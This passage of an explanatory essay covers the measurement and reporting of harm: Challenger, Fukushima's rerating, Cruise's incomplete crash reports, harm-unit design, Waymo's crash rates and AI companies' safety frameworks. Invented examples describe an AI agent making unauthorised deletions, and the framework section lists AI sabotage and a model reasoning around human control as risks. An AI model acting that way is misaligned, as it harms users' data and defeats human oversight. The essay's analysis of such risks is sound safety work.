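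The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was harsher, holding that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' maker, knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to tell senior shuttle officials. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, sets out this case, including the Commission's view that the accident was predictable. Hindsight bias may have influenced that view. But the Commission also found that NASA played down the joint problems in management briefings as the problems grew worse, which is hard to explain by shared belief alone. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan had used culture as the explanation instead of power.

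Perrow's objection fits the eve of the launch best. Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing, and managers at both organisations rejected a delay. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the preceding years, when engineers themselves helped to justify increasing erosion. The years of gradual acceptance and the managers' decision that night to overrule the warning were probably both necessary for the accident.

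### Fukushima and a fixed scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, runs from 0 for a minor deviation to 7 for a major accident. Japan had used it since 1992. An event reaches Level 7 if it releases radioactivity equivalent to more than "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels of iodine-131. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion of them.)

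On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Kobori's *Fukushima crisis initially categorized as 'incident,' not accident* reports that officials at Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, at first thought the events too minor to count as an "accident", a term the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale reserves for Level 4 and above. On 18 March NISA rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately at Level 5. On 12 April it rated them together as a single Level 7 event.

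The calculation behind the new rating is public. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a briefing from the ministry that housed the regulator, gives the estimated releases of two substances. The INES manual counts each becquerel of caesium-137 as about 40 of iodine-131, so the total is

iodine-131 + 40 × caesium-137

NISA analysed the reactors' condition and estimated releases of 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine and 6,100 of caesium, which give a total of about 370,000. The separate Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements and estimated 630,000. Both totals are well above the threshold but only about a tenth of the release from Chernobyl in 1986, which is also at Level 7 because the scale has no higher level.

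Both the estimate and the way of counting events had changed since March. The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), kept by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, records that the new rating treated the three reactors as one event. Regrouping events can change a rating without new facts, but here it probably made no difference. If the three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, which is enough for Level 7 by itself.

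The change of level looks like honest updating, because the written test stayed the same and two bodies using different methods reached the same level. NISA also labelled its ratings provisional, and METI said an expert subcommittee would set the final rating once the causes were known.

The timing is harder to defend. The heaviest emissions were on 14 to 16 March, and the Star Tribune reported that the delay of nearly a month put officials on the defensive about whether they had held back information to avoid alarming the public. A fixed scale cannot settle whether they did, because that requires knowing when officials first had usable estimates.

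The plant's operator, TEPCO, behaved worse than the regulator, which raised its rating of the accident as its estimates improved. South China Morning Post's *Ex-utility chief blamed for delayed mention of 'meltdown' in Fukushima incident* reported a TEPCO-appointed outside team's finding that the company's president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown" despite knowing the extent of the damage. His instruction led TEPCO to use a milder word than its own knowledge supported and delayed disclosure of the state of three reactors.

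### Cruise's reports on a robotaxi crash

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructs what Cruise knew and when.

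A wrong classification helped cause the injury. Cruise said in a statement that the car had pulled forward after classifying the collision as a side impact. Staff preparing to meet regulators also planned to tell them that the company's remote assistance system had classed the crash as a "minor collision", after which the car was allowed to pull over.

By 11.30 that night, Cruise's staff had raised the crash from "Sev-1" to "Sev-0" on the company's internal severity scale and paged up to 200 more employees. At least one employee said that staff abandoned the company's playbook for Sev-0 events because it required too much manual work. Senior staff concentrated instead on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact.

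At 3.45 the next morning, an engineering director at Cruise told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Senior leaders discussed it at 6.45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. The press team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

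That morning Cruise met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, a senior lawyer thought the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play a full video and explain the movement if anyone asked. The video failed before it reached the dragging. Nobody asked about it, and Cruise's staff did not bring it up. They sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 that afternoon.

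An hour later Cruise filed the written report due within one day of a crash. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but it left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about this had written the draft. He asked three people to approve it, two of them lawyers involved in that morning's meeting. The revisions changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. It did not disclose in these reports that the car had pulled her forward until the third, filed on 3 November after General Motors had pressed for fuller disclosure.

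Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that the form required only a description of the collision itself. A Cruise lawyer had drafted a similar explanation for staff, which said that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Nobody disputed the facts, but this explanation narrowed the crash, for reporting purposes, so that it ended before its most damaging part. Quinn Emanuel found the explanation hard to reconcile with the form's plain wording.

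The documents differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers did not interview the regulators. Cruise made its admission in a negotiated agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. Sending the full video is real evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA. But by the time of the ten-day report, Cruise had had a week to correct its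 first report, so confusion on the morning of the first report no longer explains the omission.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which set the civil penalty, also required Cruise to report every 90 days on the safety measures and thresholds it used, including any that would make it shrink its operations. This was close to an advance commitment, though Cruise still chose which results would make it cut back.

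### Telling updating, drift and self-serving changes apart

In the Fukushima rating, the tolerance of O-ring damage and Cruise's reports, an official description differed from an earlier or fuller one. To see why, it helps to apply the original rule to the facts known on each date. At Fukushima, applying the same rule to better estimates produces the higher level, so new facts explain the change. Under the original standard for O-rings, no erosion was acceptable at any point, but the amount that NASA tolerated changed. At Cruise, neither the rule nor the facts changed between the morning of 3 October and the third report a month later, and the omission suited the company.

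The check can show that a standard has slipped, but it gives little evidence of why. Drift and self-interest are often mixed, since a manager under pressure to launch has a reason to find the engineers' reassurance persuasive. The direction of many changes is better evidence of the cause than any single change. One switched outcome in a drug trial may have an innocent explanation. It is harder to excuse the pattern in the stroke trials described in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, where omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones.

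A reviewer running the check needs the rule as it stood before the event and a dated log of who received each piece of evidence and when. The record of each exception should include the measured value beside the original limit, the reasons written at the time, and the name of whoever approved it. Companies rarely keep all of this. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown to California's motor vehicle department, or which employees had looked at the photographs from the scene.

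Suppose the developer of an AI agent sets a limit of one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 tasks. The rate reaches 1.3, and a manager accepts it because users recovered their files. Over the next year the manager accepts 1.7, then 2.2, then 2.9. If the manager compares each rate only with the last one approved, every step looks like a rise of about a third, although the final rate is almost three times the original limit. If the developer instead announces that recoverable deletions no longer count, the log should show whether it decided this before or after learning that the rate had passed the limit.

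## How to build a harm unit, with self-driving vehicles as the worked case

The developer in that example can argue about recoverable deletions because it never defined which deletions counted. A harm unit needs that definition, along with a weight for each kind of harm, a denominator, a time window, a rule about cause and a decision on how to treat near misses. Any of these choices can change the result, so a developer should make them before it has results it may want to defend.

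Self-driving cars are the best worked case available. They act on their own in public, US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. One operator, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and publishes most of the data behind its safety figures.

### What counts as an event

American crash records use different reporting thresholds for human drivers and driverless cars. Most records of human crashes start with a police report, and NHTSA estimates that people never report 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact that caused damage. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed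 by less than 1 mph. A direct comparison would therefore compare scrapes involving driverless cars with human crashes that someone thought worth reporting to the police.

A low threshold gives a developer more events to learn from, sooner, but minor events may be a poor guide to the harms that matter most. Waymo concentrates on crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury "or worse". Without "or worse", the last count would leave out deaths, and a car whose crashes were nearly all fatal would score well on it. Similarly, a developer that counts long outages also has to count permanent data loss.

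### Weighing one harm against another

The simplest way to handle different harms is to sort them into ranked categories. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, has four. The tests for each category include environmental ones, and an accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's tests.

| Category | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
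| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Less than $100,000 |

Engineers combine the category with a probability level, from "frequent" to "improbable", to get a risk level. The higher the risk level, the more senior the official who has to accept it. The scheme treats a death and a $10 million loss alike, though it never puts a price on a life. In the previous edition the figure was $1 million. Prices rose by only about a third between the two editions, so the financial loss ranked with a death grew far faster than inflation.

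Aviation regulators set a maximum frequency for each severity category. Their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies only to "catastrophic" failures. The same guidance for large aircraft says a "hazardous" failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight-hours, and a "major" one no more than once in 100,000. With separate limits, nobody has to decide how many major failures equal a crash.

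Railways add deaths and injuries together by giving each injury a fraction of the weight of a death. In European rail statistics, a serious injury is counted as a tenth of a death. Britain's railways have long used a finer scale, on which a major injury counts as 0.1 of a death and a minor injury that companies must report by law counts as 0.005. On that scale, a year with two deaths, 50 major injuries and 1,000 reportable minor ones would come to 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 "fatalities and weighted injuries".

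Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures deaths and disabilities in years of healthy life lost:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a disability × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a crash kills someone who would have lived another 45 years and leaves someone else with a disability of weight 0.2 for ten years, the total is 45 + (0.2 × 10) = 47 DALYs. These weights come from surveys and expert judgement, and they can change a lot. In 2012 the Global Burden of Disease study cut its weight for blindness from about 0.6 to about 0.2. That revision alone reduced the harm counted for thirty years of blindness from 18 DALYs to 6.

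### Denominator, time window, cause and near misses

Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile can make the fleet look twice as bad as it is. In an example from Waymo, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi then travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, which makes one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. That equals the human rate of crashed vehicles but is twice the human rate of crashes. The mistake is easy to make with official statistics. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

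Agents have no natural equivalent of the mile, so a developer could count tasks, sessions, hours or individual commands. If a typical task takes 20 commands, switching from tasks to commands cuts the measured rate of harm to a twentieth without preventing any harm. Counting the tasks that customers request is probably the safest choice, because customers also have a record of them.

A harm unit needs two time limits. The first sets how long after an event to keep counting its consequences. Federal statistics on road deaths, for example, include people who die within 30 days of a crash. The second sets the period over which to calculate the rate. Waymo mostly pools all its driverless miles, which gives more precise estimates but makes it harder to see whether a new software release is worse than the last. Pooling would work poorly for agents, because developers replace the underlying models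 every few months and a pooled rate would mostly describe retired ones.

On cause, Waymo counts every crash its moving cars are part of, regardless of fault, which it notes is a legal question. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the federal reporting rule, is broader because it also covers a car that allegedly contributed to a crash by braking or steering, even if nothing touched it. The order treats the automation as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash still counts if the system hands over control at the last moment. Rules this broad include some harm the system did not cause, but they leave a company little room to argue that a crash should be excluded. The company can still publish a separate figure that accounts for fault.

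Near misses outnumber accidents and can give an earlier warning, but NHTSA declined to collect them because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, May 2026). That objection is weaker for software agents, whose logs can record every deletion that a permission check blocked. But a developer should keep near misses out of its harm score. Better checks may increase blocked deletions while reducing actual losses, so a combined score could rise even though the agent did less harm.

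### What an average hides

Once a developer has chosen its weights and denominator, the formula for expected harm becomes a sum over every kind of event:

expected harm per task = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

where each p is the probability of one kind of event per task and each s its severity. Suppose agent A causes 1,000 losses of $100 in every million tasks, while agent B causes one loss of $1 million in every 10 million tasks. Both have an expected loss of ten cents per task.

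A frequency-severity curve shows the difference between them. For each severity s it gives F(s), the expected number of events at least that severe:

| Loss of at least | Agent A, events per million tasks | Agent B, events per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.1 |

The area under each curve is the expected harm, which is $100,000 per million tasks for both agents, but agent A's curve is tall and narrow while agent B's is low and very wide. A regulator can draw a limit across the whole graph, as Dutch planners have done for hazardous plants. Under their limit, the yearly probability of an accident that kills ten or more people should be below one in 100,000, and that of an accident that kills 100 or more should be below one in 10 million. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold, so this limit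 is stricter about large accidents than a limit on average harm would be.

Agent B is also hard to catch in testing. In a trial of a million tasks it has about a 90 percent chance of causing no losses at all. The "rule of three" gives the most that a developer can conclude from such a clean record. If the true probability of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

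(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a million tasks without a harmful event, the developer of agent B can rule out only rates above three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. If each event costs $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3 per task.

The same arithmetic applies to road deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a new driverless system would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that researchers commonly consider such distances impractical before launch. Companies therefore start with a few cars and add more if nothing surprising happens. The paper discusses work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider this practice inevitable and offer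 a method for limiting the risk at each stage. Agent developers can also limit risk by releasing in stages. If the upper bound is one harmful event per 1,000 tasks, limiting the first release to 1,000 tasks keeps the expected number of harmful events to at most one.

The rule assumes that test tasks resemble real ones and that failures are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents, because thousands of copies of a model may share a flaw and encounter its trigger on the same day.

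### A software agent with a stopping limit

Suppose a company sells an agent that cleans up and updates customers' databases (all the figures are invented). Before launch, the company publishes three levels of harm. An event is level 1 if the agent damages data and staff restore it within an hour, level 2 if restoring it takes longer, and level 3 if any data is still missing after seven days. Events at these levels count for 1, 10 and 100 points. The company adds up the points each quarter, and if they exceed 40 per 100,000 customer-requested tasks, the agent loses its permission to delete anything until an outside reviewer reinstates it.

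In the first quarter the agent completes 500,000 tasks and causes 70 harmful events.

| | Events | Published weight | Points | Weight proposed afterwards | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Level 2 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 4 | 36 |
| Level 3 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 70 | | 250 | | 196 |
| Per 100,000 tasks | | | 50.0 | | 39.2 |
| Limit of 40 | | | Exceeded | | Met |

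Under the published weights, the agent has to stop deleting. A manager then points out that the customers in the nine level 2 events waited 90 minutes on average and lost nothing, so ten points each seems excessive. The agent would pass if the weight were 4 instead of 10.

The manager's argument is reasonable, and 4 might have been a sensible initial weight. But nobody at the company looked for reasons to raise a weight. If one of the nine customers had lost a day's trading, someone could have argued just as reasonably for a weight of 20, which would have brought the score to 68. The company can adopt the new weight fairly by applying it from the next quarter and publishing the score under both sets of weights for a while.

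The example also has a weakness that no choice of weight would fix. A single level 3 event contributes 20 of the 50 points. If the agent causes one such event per quarter on average, about 37 percent of quarters will have none, and in those quarters the same agent would score about 30 and pass. The company should therefore add a separate rule, as aviation regulators do, that any level 3 event leads to a review regardless of the total.

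### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's own researchers have published their comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of these collisions was 96 percent below the human benchmark for those with a reported injury (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent below for those with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

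Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rate for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The count could still rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

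Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities because its vehicles had none there. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how high the true crash rate could plausibly be when no crashes have been observed.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
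| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, where even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Austin, the evidence is just enough to show an improvement. In Atlanta, a clean record is still compatible with a rate higher than the human rate, although the results elsewhere make this unlikely.

Waymo treats deaths more cautiously. It has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes, but will not report a separate comparison until it has driven enough miles for a difference to be statistically detectable. This is a small advance commitment, because the company fixed the comparison before it could know the result. Waymo's public figures do not include a threshold for acceptable safety. The company says the figures are not meant to establish how safe is safe enough, which it decides before each software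 release under its own approval guidelines.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The percentage reduction in crashes depends on the human drivers as much as on the cars. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent), yet its cars have slightly more of these crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction is larger there because the human benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local rates and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

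The average driver may also be the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes the standard in its headline. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It has tested one stricter standard with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 86 percent fewer than recent models. They had 92 and 90 percent fewer injury claims, respectively. The age of the vehicles therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, but these figures don't show how its cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

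The first large independent check came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from several companies between July 2021 and December 2024, which left 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving the self-driving vehicle, as well as two with incomplete descriptions. All three researchers read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which a light knock can break. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the crashes.

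IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below the human rate. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, the overall reduction was only 35 percent, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent above the human rate. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the San Francisco result.

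The IIHS study and Waymo's analysis both found that the cars crash less often, and their results for injuries are close. Their results differ most for minor crashes, where the figure depends on a judgement about what people would report. Waymo's earlier data showed the same pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, injury crashes were 80 percent lower but police-reported crashes were only 55 percent lower. A company that had not chosen its measure beforehand could truthfully have reported either figure as its reduction in crashes.

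### How the federal reporting order has changed

Except for the Swiss Re comparison, which uses insurance claims, these studies take their driverless crashes from reports under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which Cruise broke in 2023 and NHTSA has amended three times. The order applied to a list of named companies. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), they had to report promptly any crash that caused a death, a hospital-treated injury, a tow-away or an airbag deployment, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report all other crashes with an injury or property damage monthly, and a company with no crashes had to confirm that.

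NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) introduced a new web form in August 2021 but did not change the reporting criteria. The April 2023 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report driverless crashes that involved only a tow-away or an airbag deployment. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the industry had wanted a longer deadline from early on. The amendment also defined when a system counts as engaged.

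NHTSA's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day deadline for all serious crashes. It also reduced the number of minor crashes that companies must report. If a crash is likely to have done $1,000 of damage or less, the company now has to report it only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. When another driver lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi, the crash no longer appears in the data. A company's total could have fallen in the summer of 2025 without any change in how its cars drove.

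NHTSA had practical reasons for the changes. In its 2026 notice, the agency said that after thousands of reports it had found minor collisions less useful for detecting defects, and that some of the cuts would save companies 5,639 hours of work a year. The new threshold is also closer to the one at which human drivers must report a crash to the police, which should make future comparisons easier.

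The wording may exclude some injury crashes, although NHTSA's notice and Waymo both describe injury crashes as still reportable. Suppose the driver who bumps the stationary robotaxi does $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck, but the passenger does not go to hospital. The five-day category covers injuries only when someone is taken to hospital for treatment, and the monthly category depends on property damage, so neither seems to apply. Waymo may report such crashes anyway. If it did not, its reported injury rate would fall. Front-to-rear collisions like this one make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

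NHTSA nevertheless handled the revision well in several respects. It published the new rules more than seven weeks before they took effect and kept the old ones enforceable for earlier crashes. It also archives data from earlier versions separately. The definition of a crash has stayed the same since 2021, and the agency said it kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare.

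The largest gap in the data is mileage. NHTSA does not require companies to report it, and of the operators that IIHS studied, only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. In 2026 NHTSA again declined to ask for mileage, explaining that its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage and covers every company that reports, but can't show how often a company's cars crash. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would identify measures to predict and track the safety of these vehicles.

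### Harms that resist a common unit

Many people object to adding leaked medical records and deleted spreadsheets into one total, and any weights used to do so will be partly arbitrary. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm, as aviation regulators do for each level of severity. The developer then can't rank two agents if one leaks more and the other deletes more, but that may not matter much, since crossing any one limit is enough reason to stop an agent. Separate limits still leave some comparison implicit, because a company that spends its safety budget on preventing leaks and not deletions has implicitly judged which is worse. Publishing weights at least allows customers to dispute that judgement.

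Diffuse harms are harder to measure. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond report on a 2023 workshop whose participants described a "death by a thousand cuts". Their main example was a social media user who develops a poor body image from scrolling a feed. One such case may seem minor, but a system that reaches millions of people every day can do catastrophic harm in total. They propose measuring harm by combining its severity for each person with the number of people the system reaches.

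That works only if somebody can detect the small harms. Einarsson and colleagues point out that harms to society often come from systems that are working correctly, so no error appears in a log. If an office agent slowly makes its users worse at checking their own work, there will be no incident to record on any single day. The developer would have to test users' skills before they start and again a year later, and compare them with people who don't use the agent. Before releasing the product, it can still commit to the test, the date and the size of decline that would matter.

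A lower rate of harm does not guarantee less total harm. A driverless fleet with an 80 percent lower crash rate would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the drivers it replaces to cause more crashes, which is unlikely. But software agents are easy to copy, and a company could run five or fifty times as many tasks as its staff once did. An agent that is safer per task than a person may therefore do far more damage in total, so developers of agents need a limit on total harm as well as on the rate.

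### Units that invite gaming

If a company faces consequences for its score on a harm unit, it has a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. It could run millions of trivial tasks to enlarge the denominator, or record a 65-minute recovery as 59 minutes. Under the 2025 reporting order, a company's duty to report a light collision can depend on whether its car struck the other vehicle or was struck by it, and the company usually writes the first account. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of the reports, though it checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints.

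The best defence is a second set of records. Waymo lists the federal report numbers of the crashes in its analysis, so outsiders can recount them, but they have to trust its mileage figures. An agent's developer could do better, because the hosting company and the customer often keep logs of the same tasks. A unit is also harder to game if it combines measures that respond differently to the same manipulation. For example, a company can lower its rate per task by splitting tasks, but this doesn't change its total number of missing records.

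Some attempts to improve the score are welcome. If the database company in the invented example builds faster backups so that fewer events reach level 2, its customers get their data back sooner. Persuading customers not to report problems would improve the score by the same amount but leave them worse off. A reviewer can't tell the two apart from the score alone, and so has to look at how the company improved it.

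## Harm levels and capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Waymo can count its crashes, but the developers of the most capable AI models write their safety frameworks mainly about catastrophes that have not happened, so they rely mostly on capability thresholds. METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements that company policies share, but the policies differ more in how they define harm.

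### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety measures also address lesser harms.

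OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it passes five tests. The ability must have a plausible route to causing harm, the harm must be severe, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This last test excludes damage that builds up slowly and can still be repaired, however large the total. Three areas pass all five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research).

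OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. Both levels use the same definition of severe harm, so they do not rank harms by severity.

Anthropic gives no figure for harm in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It has four thresholds:

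- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- AI that significantly helps stronger groups, such as teams with expert backing, to make weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19.
- AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
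- AI that can replace or dramatically speed up top research teams. As a working test, Anthropic asks whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

The comparison with COVID-19 comes closest to a unit of harm, but Anthropic does not specify whether it means deaths, economic losses or both. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, one of OpenAI's three areas. For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own planned response and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

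OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a different definition of harm.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm level | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from one incident | No figure |
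| Risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
| Thresholds | High and Critical abilities in each area | Three tiers of ability in each area except manipulation | Four descriptions of ability or use |
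| Required response | High: security controls, and safeguards before release. Critical: a halt in development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | A company plan at each threshold, plus recommendations for the industry |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, compared them as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework covered the widest range of risks, including harmful manipulation and a model's ability to reason its way around human control, but it relied heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

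Meta started from outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows best security practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor login. It wrote a threat scenario for each outcome and listed the abilities that could enable it. A break-in is an event, so it is closer to harm than an ability is, but Meta did not specify a number of victims or dollars lost. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own five tests. xAI also published concrete scenarios, but its final version of August 2025 left out the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft.

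### Why OpenAI has two figures for harm

The second figure exists because California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets its own numerical definition of the catastrophic risks that a developer's framework has to cover. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law and the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for a similar document on systemic risks. It kept the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic similarly deals with the California figures in separate compliance documents.

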